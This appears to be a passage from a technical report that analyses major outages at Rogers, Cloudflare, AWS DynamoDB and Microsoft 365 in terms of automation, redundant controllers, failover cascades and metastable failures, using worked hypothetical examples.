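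Rogers's radio masts had no rule to stop transmitting when they lost the core network, and this made it harder to call 911. Because the masts kept transmitting, many phones stayed on the Rogers network instead of switching to a competitor's. Other carriers' networks were working, and more phones might have looked for one if the masts had stopped. When Facebook's name servers withdrew, there was no such substitute. Whether withdrawal helps depends on what else is still working, and neither the masts nor the name servers could check that.

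Rogers has since limited what its core routers accept, built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other carriers. It also has a new risk algorithm, which Xona Partners says would have rated the deletion as high risk. Rogers had not finished separating its mobile and fixed-line cores when the review appeared. According to the CRTC's case file, *General Information*, Rogers told the regulator in July 2025 that it had carried out every measure the review recommended, and repeated this a year later.

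### Cloudflare: an empty value

Some of Cloudflare's customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them. On 20 February 2026 the company mistakenly stopped announcing about 1,100 of the 4,306 such blocks. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) trace the mistake to a new automated task that was supposed to remove only the blocks customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Staff had previously removed these by hand.

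The task requested a list of blocks with the label "pending_delete" but gave the label no value. The program that received the request found the value empty, so it ignored the label and returned every customer's block. The task then began to delete everything on the list. Tuber and Trumic locate the bug in the task's request, but they also fault the interface between the two programs, which had not made clear what form the label should take. Returning a full list and deleting a list of unwanted blocks are each harmless on their own.

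The task ran from 17:56 to 18:46 UTC, when an engineer stopped it. It was withdrawing about 22 blocks a minute and at that rate would have withdrawn the rest in another two and a half hours. Laravel (2026), a customer that hosts software for others, reported that its applications and databases kept running but were unreachable for about 3 hours and 15 minutes. Cloudflare's control systems still worked, so many customers could re-announce their blocks themselves. About 300 blocks took longer to restore because the task had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline, which ends at 23:03, adds up to 5 hours and 7 minutes.

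Cloudflare had written the task for a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which aimed to replace risky manual work with automated changes that spread gradually. The task ran before the gradual rollout was in place, so any change to the address database still took effect across the whole network at once. Only the task's own pace limited the damage to a quarter of the blocks. Engineers had tested the steps that a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own.

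The company promised a stricter request format, saved copies of the configuration that engineers could restore quickly, and a circuit breaker to halt changes that withdraw too many blocks or withdraw them too fast. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) declared the programme complete on 1 May.

### What a check would have needed to know

A check on Facebook's command needed to determine which routers the command would affect, regardless of its author's intent, and how much capacity would remain. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) describes a system that does this for a backbone with more than 25 data centres. The system limits how many operations can run at once within a group of devices. It also simulates the network to confirm that capacity will still exceed demand, given other work and existing outages. Accounting for other work matters because jobs that are safe separately can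 be unsafe together. In one case, crews worked on two of three fibre paths at the same time, and the network lost a significant amount of traffic.

At Rogers, the change deleted a filter, and reading the change alone would have revealed little. Checking it required the rest of the distribution routers' configuration, the number of routes they would release without the filter, and the number a core router could hold. A realistic laboratory copy of the network could have supplied all three. At Cloudflare, it would have been enough to count the blocks on the task's list before deleting any and compare the total with the number of removals customers had requested.

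Simple limits would have caught all of these changes, and they can be checked without knowing a change's purpose. Examples are draining no more than a few backbone routers at once, accepting no more routes than memory allows, and never withdrawing hundreds of blocks in an hour. Hazard analysis can derive such limits systematically, but the limits are less useful against smaller changes. A job that cut some of Facebook's sites off from the data centres might leave plenty of capacity overall and still remove name servers. Predicting this would require a check that included the withdrawal rule.

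Checks also fail, as Facebook's audit tool did, and they can hold up work. Subraveti reports that health checks frustrated engineers by blocking changes because of unrelated faults, and that the scheduling system could not protect against work that nobody had entered in it. Some crews removed circuits that were still in use. Having people review everything is not a realistic alternative on the network Subraveti describes, where humans are involved in fewer than 0.5% of the more than one million operations each year.

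A router can restore its previous configuration automatically unless the engineer confirms the new one within a set time. An engineer who has lost access because of the change cannot confirm it, so the router undoes the change. This safeguard does not depend on predicting what a change will do. Rogers had not switched it on, and Xona Partners is unsure whether it would have helped with the distribution routers. It might have been more useful at Facebook, where the command cut the connection engineers needed to reverse it, provided each router kept its own timer and copy of the old settings.

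## Two automated processes in conflict: the Amazon outage of October 2025

The Facebook and Rogers outages began when someone changed the network. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, lost access to its DynamoDB database service because copies of one maintenance program updated the same DNS record in the wrong order. DynamoDB was still running, but for almost three hours its main address in northern Virginia pointed to no servers. Other AWS services that depended on it took until the following afternoon to recover.

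AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the event from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day, a span of 14 hours and 32 minutes. TechTarget's *AWS cloud outage reveals vendor concentration risk* gives about nine hours, which is too short. The TechTarget article lists Snapchat, Signal, Fortnite and McDonald's mobile ordering among the services that went down. Some of the affected companies had no contract with AWS but bought software from suppliers that did.

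### The planner and the enactors

DynamoDB receives its traffic through hundreds of load balancers in each region, which spread requests over the servers behind them. Amazon often adds capacity or moves traffic away from faulty equipment, so the DNS records that direct customers to the load balancers change constantly. Two programs maintain these records. The DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, which lists load balancers with a weight that sets each one's share of the traffic. The DNS Enactor takes the latest plan and enters it in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. If the planner fails, the last plan stays in force.

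Engineers may need the enactor to steer traffic away from a failing data centre, so it has to work during a disaster. AWS runs three copies in each region, each in a different availability zone with its own buildings and equipment. All three do the same work, so updates continue if one fails.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described the design in a talk at Amazon's re:Invent conference, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An enactor builds a complete new set of records instead of editing the ones customers are using, then changes one record at the top, called an alias, to point to the new set. The enactor can return to an earlier plan by changing only the alias, provided the earlier set still exists. The enactors therefore keep recent sets, but they delete much older ones because the team was worried about filling Route 53.

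The enactors also take turns updating DynamoDB's endpoints, the names to which customers can connect. Each region has several endpoints, and each endpoint has a lock, a record naming the enactor that may currently update it. An enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but a tool for repairing DynamoDB cannot depend on it, so the team put its locks in Route 53. Howard says that simultaneous updates would have been safe without locks. The team added them to make the system easier to reason about.

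### The race

A race condition is a defect whose effect depends on the order in which concurrent actions happen. In the sequence below, enactor A is delayed and enactor B is fast. Howard made up the plan numbers for his talk.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts to work through the endpoints.
2. A repeatedly finds a lock taken and has to wait. Meanwhile the planner writes many newer plans.
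3. Enactor B picks up plan 145 and quickly applies it to every endpoint. It then starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
4. A obtains the lock for the main endpoint and installs plan 110 over plan 145.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. But plan 110 is now the active plan, so every address for the main endpoint disappears with it.

AWS's summary describes two enactors. In Howard's version, all three enactors were busy, and the third was installing plan 146, but the mechanism is the same.

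The summary attributes step 2 to "unusually high delays", a phrase that Howard later called too ambiguous. One enactor lost the contest for the lock several times in a row, although the team expected all three to lose about equally often. In a hypothetical case where three enactors have equal chances at every attempt, a given enactor would lose ten times in a row about 1.7% of the time ((2/3)^10 ≈ 0.017). Such a streak is rare in any one trial but not in a program that runs all day in every region. The lock, which the team had added for simplicity, therefore caused the delay that exposed the defect.

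### Why the check was out of date

Enactor A compared its plan with the active one only once, before it began. The result was correct at the time, and updates were normally quick enough for it to stay correct. But by the time A reached the main endpoint, B had already replaced the active plan, and A was still relying on the old comparison.

Neither of the other safeguards covered this gap. The lock stopped two enactors from updating an endpoint at once, but it did not put their updates in the right order. Route 53 applies each batch of changes completely or not at all, so an endpoint got one whole plan rather than a mixture. Enactor A had made its comparison outside the batch, so nothing repeated it when the change took effect.

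B was also acting on old information. Its clean-up measured age against plan 145, which B had just installed but A had since replaced. Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* infers that the clean-up did not check which plan was active. In Leveson's terms, both enactors had an outdated process model, and each one's actions would have been safe if its model had been correct.

Programmers have long known of this type of error. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that takes a lock with a time limit and then pauses, perhaps while its programming language clears unused memory. When the program resumes, the lock has expired and another program may hold it, but the first program writes its data anyway. Checking the lock again just before writing doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network can delay the write. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub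 in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

Two outsiders reproduced the Amazon race with model checkers, programs that check every possible order of events in a simplified system. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled one planner and two enactors, with the rule that an enactor must never delete the active plan. The checker found a sequence that broke this rule, in which a slow enactor installed plan 3 after a fast one had installed plan 4. When Younas made the enactor's steps indivisible, so that no other enactor could act between them, the violation no longer occurred.

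Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, started from a machine translation of that model. The translation treated the enactor's whole job as one indivisible step, so no race could appear until he split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. A modeler can therefore miss an interaction by assuming that nothing can happen between two steps. Both men worked from Amazon's public description, so their models show that the sequence Amazon described is enough to cause the failure, but can't confirm what its software actually did.

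### Why the automation could not repair the record

The planner was still producing good plans, and the next one should have restored the addresses. Howard says that the outage would then have been large but short. Another safeguard prevented this recovery. Each time an enactor installed a plan, it also updated a rollback record to point to the previously active plan, so that an operator could return to it quickly. The two changes were made in a single batch, so either both took effect or neither did. Because the active plan had been deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and the software could not handle that. The whole batch failed each time, so no enactor could install any new plan.

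The engineers had practised for times when an enactor could not make progress, but many of their repair tools depended on the enactor still being usable. The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers took 15 minutes to find it among the rest. The team had also labelled its records with long random identifiers, which work well for machines but were hard for tired people to compare at night.

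By 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the failure, the engineers had traced it to DynamoDB's DNS records. They restored a few internal connections and tools by 1:15 and all the records by 2:25. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as resolvers discarded their stored answers. During the outage, queries had returned valid replies with no addresses, which resolvers tend to keep longer than ordinary answers.

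### The rest of the outage

DynamoDB was unreachable for only about a fifth of the disruption. The table gives AWS's times for the main phases, some of which overlap.

| What was failing or limited | Pacific time, 19–20 October | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| Leases on the physical servers behind EC2 | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | 3 h 3 min |
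| Network settings for new virtual servers | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. | 4 h 15 min |
| Connections through some load balancers | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | 4 h 6 min |
| Requests for new virtual servers, as engineers lifted limits | 11:23 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 2 h 27 min |

EC2 is Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that host them and holds a lease on each machine, which it must renew every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 p.m. and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start a new one on a machine without a lease.

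When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. This took so long that attempts expired before they could finish, and the manager put them back in the queue. Suppose a manager can process 100 requests a second and each request expires after 60 seconds. It can clear a queue of 6,000 in time, but in a queue of 60,000 the last request will wait ten minutes. If the manager still processes expired requests, almost all its work is wasted and the queue does not shrink. An overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone is called a metastable failure.

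The engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 the manager held all its leases again.

This passed the backlog on to Network Manager, the system that sends each new virtual server the settings it needs to communicate. Network Manager now had hours of delayed changes to deliver. By 6:21 it was delivering them late, so EC2 was starting virtual servers that had no working network connection.

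### Health checks that removed working capacity

Amazon's network load balancers pass customers' traffic to groups of servers, usually in EC2. A separate system regularly tests the load balancers and the servers and takes any that fail out of service. That morning it was bringing new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so tests failed even though the equipment was healthy. When a later test succeeded, the system put the equipment back, and some of it went in and out of service repeatedly.

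These changes increased the load on the testing system, which delayed its results. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole availability zones out of use for some load balancers. If an application had spread its work equally over three zones, each running at half capacity, losing one would have raised the other two to 75% of capacity, and losing two would have left the third with 150% of the work it could handle.

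AWS's *failure management* guidance warns customers that health checks can widen a failure if they include a non-essential dependency, and that they can burden the system they test. All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) describes how, in general, a system under stress slows down just when it has more changes to make, and how clients then slow it further by retrying.

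A failed check, like a Facebook name server's lost connection, did not show whether the problem affected one server or many. Monitoring systems detected the failures at 6:52 a.m., and engineers then began work. At 9:36 a.m. they turned off the automatic failover. This returned the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. AWS's overview says the errors lasted until 2:09 p.m., but that is when the engineers turned the failover back on.

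Other automatic repairs had similar effects. At Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, the failed checks caused some internal servers to shut down, and Amazon could not easily replace them while EC2 was still limiting launches. Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, automatically replaces machines whose security credentials have expired. It began replacements that could not finish, and some customers could not use their databases until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, long after the official end of the event.

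The customer support website moved to another region, as its designers intended. It was built to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system responded with invalid data, so the website turned away legitimate customers.

AWS had seen slow recoveries of this kind before. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *AID*, examined 13 major AWS outages from 2011 to 2020 and judged that five were related to dependencies between services, which slowed the recovery in three cases. In November 2020, for example, AWS could not notify customers in the normal way because its notification service relied on one of the failed services.

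### The defect and the interaction

The enactor's software contained a latent defect that allowed one enactor to delete a plan another had just activated, and its rollback code could not handle the result. According to Howard, Route 53 behaved normally throughout. The defect had no effect until an enactor fell far behind, the planner kept producing plans, and another enactor began its clean-up at the wrong moment. AWS names the race condition as the root cause, while Demirbas calls the DNS defect only the trigger and attributes the size of the outage to deeper weaknesses. The phase times favour Demirbas's explanation of the size, because disruption continued for about 12 hours after the DNS records were repaired.

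Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that all five mechanisms involved in the DNS failure existed to improve reliability: the redundant enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing batches and the rollback record. Each was a sensible way to handle a particular kind of failure.

After the outage, Amazon's engineers built a formal model and found that the original design was correct, but that later changes to the software had departed from it in small ways. Checking the design at the start would therefore not have revealed the defect. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the race too, because it needs such precise timing that a test could run a million times without producing it.

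The team used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the model with the code that had been running. The assistant found differences that had led to the race and others that were only simplifications in the model. It was less reliable on the logs. It put the first failure at 6:49:33 UTC, but the addresses had vanished at 6:48, so what it had found was an effect of the failure.

### Redundant controllers and shared state

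AWS describes the enactors as operating "fully independently", and a power cut in one zone would have left the other two running. But they all wrote to the same records, so each could undo or delete another's changes. Three controllers that disagree will issue conflicting commands, unlike three sensors, which can disagree without harm if something compares their readings.

A single enactor that finished one plan before starting the next would have avoided this race condition. But it would have stopped updating DNS whenever its own zone failed, which is when engineers might want to move traffic. DynamoDB can still run for a while on old records. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide on the morning of the outage and did not have it running again in every region until 28 October. Redundancy protected the service against a halt in updates, which it could tolerate for days under normal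 conditions, but introduced a failure that disrupted it immediately.

AWS could also keep three enactors but make conflicts between them harmless. Younas suggests letting an enactor check, apply and clean up without interruption. This would need one lock for all the endpoints, and a stalled enactor could then hold up everything. Demirbas thinks AWS divided the work for speed, but Howard says speed hardly mattered and the team avoided a shared lock because it would have complicated the system.

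The usual alternative is to have the shared resource check each write as it arrives. The documentation of etcd, a data store for coordinating programs, demonstrates a version in which every request carries a number and the storage rejects any request whose number is out of date. Amazon's locks already worked on a similar principle. Each batch of changes began by deleting the lock record, specifying the contents the enactor expected, and the entire batch failed if the record had changed. The clean-up could have checked a record of the active plan in the same way, and the deletion in step 5 would then have failed because the active plan was no longer 145.

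A safeguard on the deletion matters more than one on the overwrite in step 4, because an empty record can't direct any traffic. An old plan usually can until the next update, and operators sometimes need to go back to one deliberately.

Entropic Thoughts argues that STPA would have revealed these problems before the outage. In STPA, analysts ask when each action a controller can take would be dangerous to take or to omit. Deleting a plan is dangerous when the plan is active, so they would next ask how an enactor could detect this. The analysis also finds that the planner got no feedback from the enactors, so it kept issuing plans while one enactor was falling behind. But the analysis was written with knowledge of Amazon's account and used the timeline to work out how the system functioned. It shows that STPA's questions lead to the defect quickly, but not that Amazon's engineers would have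 picked it out from the other problems the method raises.

### Amazon's remedies

AWS had fixed the race condition by 22 October and deployed the fix to every region by 28 October. It also promised further protection against incorrect DNS plans, without giving details. For the EC2 failures, it said it would test how the DropletWorkflow Manager recovers and limit new work according to the length of the queue in the system that distributes network settings. It will also cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover.

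Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) observes that the cap is more automation, added to control automation that had been added for reliability. Without rejecting the cap, it argues that Amazon should prepare equally for failures nobody has imagined, by giving engineers spare capacity, manual switches and the experience to use them. The switch that turned off the failover at 9:36 a.m. supports this argument. The cap, like the simple limits that would have caught the changes at Facebook and Rogers, works regardless of what led to the wrong decision. However, it may also keep a load balancer sending traffic to equipment that really has failed.

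Howard described two larger changes. The first was to have the planner write fewer new plans, since most of them concerned capacity that Amazon had arranged weeks or months ahead. He thinks the race would never have surfaced if it had done so. The second was to send routine changes through a slow path and reserve a fast one for emergencies, but engineers would then seldom use the fast path, which they most needed to trust.

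The other change, already under way, divides DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own DNS name and its own system for managing that name. A similar race would then cut off only one cell's customers instead of a whole region's. Other parts of DynamoDB were already divided into cells on the day of the outage, but DNS management was not. To finish the work, Amazon needs customers to update the software they use to connect.

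## Failover that spread the failure: the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, people around the world lost access to their mailboxes in Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365. Microsoft's traffic system removed servers that had stopped responding and sent their work to the remaining servers, which then stopped responding too. At Amazon a year earlier, by contrast, automatic failover had removed equipment that was often healthy.

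The main disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. The outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, GP practices and community services, some of which cancelled operations or went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

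Microsoft revised its explanation twice. It first attributed the outage to an earlier "network capacity upgrade", whose effects had surfaced after a recent network change. Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president, posted a fuller account on 16 November, and Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) followed on 20 November. In both, Microsoft attributes the outage to a latent defect in the Windows software on its gateway servers. The two accounts rely on Microsoft's own records and differ on several details.

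### A lock that mattered on large machines

Outlook and other mail programs reach Exchange Online through a gateway, a large group of servers that accept connections and pass them on. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix it had written specifically for these servers. Under certain kinds of load, the fix made tasks inside a Windows process wait for one another, a defect that ordinary Windows machines did not have.

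The tasks were waiting for a lock, which, like the locks in Amazon's DNS system, lets only one task make a change at a time. Lock contention is the delay that builds up when many tasks need the same lock.

Extra processor cores can make contention worse because more tasks reach the lock at once. In a hypothetical example, each connection needs 1 millisecond of ordinary processing and holds the lock for another 0.05 milliseconds. One core can handle about 950 connections a second, and the lock can serve at most 20,000. A machine with 8 cores runs out of processing power at about 7,600 connections a second, when the lock is in use only 38% of the time. A machine with 32 cores could process about 30,000, but the lock limits it to 20,000. Each connection beyond that limit occupies memory while it waits, and may also use processor time by repeatedly checking whether the lock is free.

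Microsoft's gateway servers ran out of memory and processor time. The company's load tests had missed the problem because its laboratories mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores and a different mix of traffic, as ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains. Testing on weak machines is a sensible way to check whether the slowest equipment can handle the load, but it was a mistake to assume that faster equipment would handle it at least as well.

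Microsoft also released the fix gradually over several weeks and then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. A gradual release limits the damage from a change that fails soon after installation, but protects much less against one that fails only in unusual traffic, because the change may have reached every server before that traffic arrives.

### How the safety margin disappeared

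Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems, built differently so that one could take over from the other. At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, the chat and meeting service. Teams automatically moved to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. It was about 8 p.m. in New York, and the gateway handled the extra traffic without difficulty. The outage began 15 hours later, at 11:20 a.m. in New York and 8:20 a.m. in California, during the North American peak.

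Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service that morning. Lamanna had attributed this to "an unrelated issue from the previous day", though he also said that routine maintenance was about to return the servers to use. The final report calls it planned maintenance, and IBTimes UK specifies that Microsoft was deploying a new version of the service. The two explanations imply different risks, because an unrelated fault is a chance event, whereas Microsoft has to take servers out of service for every new version and can choose when to do it. If the final report is right, the gateway was regularly running with this smaller margin.

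A hypothetical fleet of servers shows how such conditions combine. One hundred identical servers share 100 units of load equally, and a server fails if its load exceeds 1.35 units.

| Situation | Servers running | Total load | Load on each server | Further losses that bring down the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in service | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 26 |
| 14 offline | 86 | 100 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 14 offline and 10% more traffic | 86 | 110 | 1.28 | 5 |

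If every server is in use and 25 fail, the remaining 75 carry 1.33 units each, which is within the limit. If one more fails, the other 74 carry just over 1.35 each, which puts them all over the limit. Real servers would not all fail at the same instant, but each failure raises the load on the others, much as the load of a failed power line moves to neighbouring lines. Maintenance and extra traffic together cut the number of failures the fleet can survive from 25 to 4. Users would not notice the difference, because all three fleets serve them equally well until the limit is reached.

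At Microsoft, most of the servers failed in less than two hours. Lamanna wrote that more than 80% of them were unresponsive at the lowest point, while the final report gives that figure for North America.

The final report says that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the peak were together "within normal operating parameters" and would have caused no disruption without the defect. The invented fleet suggests this can be true but incomplete. If servers without the defect could each carry 2 units, the fleet with 14 servers offline and 10% more traffic could lose another 31 and keep working, but losing a 32nd would bring down the rest. The defect lowered the limit, but redistributing the traffic spread the failure, and could do so again after any event that disabled enough servers.

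A long record of successful failovers would not have revealed this. Lamanna told colleagues that the affected component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to a memo described in The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). If traffic management had absorbed those failures by moving load elsewhere, each would have seemed to show that the method worked. An owner of the invented fleet who had seen it survive the loss of 5, 10 and 25 servers would have had no warning that it could not survive the loss of a 26th.

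### From North America to other regions

Redirecting traffic is the right response when a server has broken hardware, since the others usually have room for its work, but not when load disabled the server and the others are close to the same limit. Facebook's withdrawal rule had a similar weakness, because it suited a fault at one site but not one that affected all sites.

Microsoft divides its gateway into thousands of capacity units spread over several regions, and it expected the isolation between them to contain a failure. According to the technology news site iTnews, Lamanna said the isolation had not worked "due to a separate issue", which he did not describe. As a result, once North American capacity was exhausted, traffic moved to other regions and disrupted them too, according to the final report.

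An overload can spread beyond a region because a barrier malfunctions or because the traffic system is allowed to send work across it. Lamanna's wording suggests a malfunction, and Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) also says that a containment mechanism failed. Repairing the mechanism would not be enough if the rules still allowed one region to send another unlimited work.

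Suppose another region has 50 servers of the same kind as the invented fleet. It is night there, so they carry only 30 units and have room for another 37.5 (50 × 1.35 − 30). If all 110 units from the first region arrive, each server has to carry 2.8 units and the second region fails too. If the second region accepts at most 30 units from outside, its servers carry 1.2 units each and keep working, but the system has to refuse the other 80. Engineers call this deliberate refusal load shedding. Such a limit would have left many North Americans without email on 12 November, but it might have spared customers elsewhere.

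Failover also shortened the outage for some services. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the other gateway system and recovered earlier, although features that needed Exchange data, such as calendars, still failed. Exchange Online could not do the same. Building two different gateways therefore helped somewhat, even though Teams traffic had contributed to overloading one of them.

The other gateway must have been usable again by the time these services moved to it. If it was already usable before the American morning, returning Teams to it at that point would have removed one of the conditions for the outage. Even after a failover restores service to users, the system is less able to handle another problem until someone reverses the failover.

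### Why recovery took so long

Engineers took three hours to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers and not a surge in traffic, according to the timeline in El Cronista (2026). The two are easy to confuse because both increase the load on the servers that are still running.

Facebook's and Rogers's engineers had lost many of their communication tools, but Microsoft's still had Teams and exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats. Amanda Silver, a corporate vice-president, wrote in a memo that they had worked in a "fog of war". Diagnostic data was scattered across several systems, and the responders struggled to keep track of one another's hypotheses and decisions.

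The defect was hard to remove even after it was found. Engineers can usually undo a recent change by reinstalling the previous version or turning off a feature flag, a switch that disables new code without a reinstall. Lamanna wrote that the normal methods could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. The previous version presumably contained the July change too, and a version from before July would have lacked every later improvement, including security fixes. Microsoft therefore had to write a new update that restored the earlier code for handling connections.

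Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the group. By 7:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, they had reversed the July change on part of the capacity. The main disruption lasted almost nine more hours.

Servers that returned to service were often overwhelmed immediately by waiting traffic and stopped responding again. If all the servers in the invented fleet are down and engineers bring back five while the load is 110 units, each gets 22 units, about 16 times its limit. Even with the defect corrected, each server could handle only 2 units. The engineers must either bring back most of the fleet together or admit only as much traffic as the working servers can handle.

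Microsoft's automatic recovery tools could not manage a failure this large. Engineers updated servers in big blocks, sometimes more than half a region at a time, and restored traffic gradually. A mistake in the update would have reached many servers at once, but with most of the North American gateway already down, Microsoft had less to lose by accepting that risk.

Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 4:15 UTC on 14 November, after monitoring the service and processing delayed email. It had extended the period for retrying deliveries from 24 to 48 hours. All queued business messages eventually arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired.

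### Failures that outlast their trigger

An overload that outlasts its trigger, like Amazon's backlog of leases, is a metastable failure. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues set out the theory in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They call a system stable if it would recover by itself, and vulnerable if a strong enough trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a brief loss of equipment, could leave it stuck. Owners often run systems in a vulnerable state for long periods because this uses the equipment more fully.

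Retries are a simple example, shown here with invented numbers. A server can answer 1,000 requests a second, and users make 700. If a request gets no answer in time, the user's program repeats it once. A ten-second network fault leaves every request unanswered, so the programs send up to 1,400 a second. When the network returns, the server is still receiving more requests than it can handle. Its queue grows until answers arrive too late, which causes more repeats. The server stays overloaded even though the network works and users are making only 700 new requests a second.

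If users made fewer than 500 requests a second, the repeats could not push the total above 1,000, and the server would clear its queue and recover. Between 500 and 1,000, the server works well on an ordinary day, but a network fault can start an overload that continues after the network is repaired. An engineer then has to intervene, for example by switching off the repeats or refusing most requests until the queue is empty.

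For this reason Bronson and colleagues treat the sustaining loop as the root cause and give less weight to the trigger. Many different events can start the same loop, so preventing one of them leaves the system vulnerable to the rest. Cook would object to naming any single root cause, but the advice to look for the loop is useful whether or not it is called the root cause, because engineers can change the loop before they know what the next trigger will be.

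*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, analyses 22 cases of the pattern found in public incident reports from 11 organisations. It distinguishes triggers that add load from triggers that reduce capacity, and it divides loops in the same way. Some loops, such as retries, create additional work, while others make the system less able to do the work it already has. Amazon's backlog contained a loop that created additional work.

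Microsoft's outage had triggers of both kinds. Teams and the morning peak added load, and maintenance had reduced capacity. The cascade was a loop in which each server that stopped responding brought the next one closer to its limit, so capacity kept falling. A similar loop then hindered the recovery, when waiting traffic disabled servers that had just returned. The outage also lasted much longer than the peak that set it off. North American demand must have been far below its level of the previous morning by 2:20 a.m. in New York, when the first part of the repair took effect.

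The clearest sign of a metastable failure is that restarted servers failed again. The length of the outage alone does not prove there was a loop, because some of the delay was ordinary repair work. A frozen server stays frozen until someone restarts it, even if it receives no traffic, and engineers had to restart each of Microsoft's servers twice.

The defect also complicates the comparison. A purely metastable failure can continue even when every component works correctly, but Microsoft's servers remained defective until the engineers updated them. The servers had carried normal traffic with the defect for three months, so the engineers might have been able to restore service by restarting the whole gateway with most traffic blocked and installing the update later. That would have been risky if they could not finish the update before the next American morning.

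*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, proposes a way to find vulnerable states before an outage. Engineers start with simple mathematical models of the system, which are quick to run, and use the results to decide what to simulate in detail and test on real equipment. Microsoft would have needed a similar method in addition to better load tests. Testing a single server with enough cores could have exposed the lock contention, but not the cascade, which appears only when many servers share the same load.

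### Smaller zones and a one-hour target

Microsoft plans to divide the gateway's capacity into smaller zones and to change both how it redistributes traffic and what Teams does when its usual gateway fails. Silver's memo adds load shedding and faster recovery. These measures would do more to limit the size of an outage than to prevent one, although Windows Central expects them to prevent similar outages if Microsoft completes them.

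Partitioning also makes small outages more likely, unless the owner pays for more spare servers. Suppose an engineer splits the invented fleet of 100 servers into five groups, each with 20 servers and 20 units of load. If 6 servers fail in one group, the remaining 14 have to carry 1.43 units each, and the group goes down, taking a fifth of the users with it. The undivided fleet would have survived 25 failures. However, when the fleet is split, a failure in one group cannot disable the other four.

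The company also aims to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. Jason Henderson, who heads the division that runs the core of Microsoft 365, wants urgent security fixes to be safely deployed worldwide in the same time. In a separate recent incident, one urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server. Faster deployment conflicts with gradual release, because any defect in a fix would also reach every server within an hour.

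On 12 November the engineers took three hours just to rule out a surge in traffic. Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help engineers read diagnostic data, which may shorten that stage. But a one-hour target leaves little time to find an unknown defect, write an update and install it on thousands of servers. To meet the target in a similar outage, Microsoft would mainly have to rely on measures that work before anyone knows the cause, such as refusing excess traffic and keeping the overload within one region.

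## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and models of linked networks

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Power plants had been disconnecting from the grid for about a minute and a half. Each disconnection raised the voltage at the remaining plants, causing more of them to disconnect. Microsoft's overloaded servers failed in a similar sequence, but a traffic system moved the load in that case, whereas on a grid the power lines carry a disturbance from one plant to the next.

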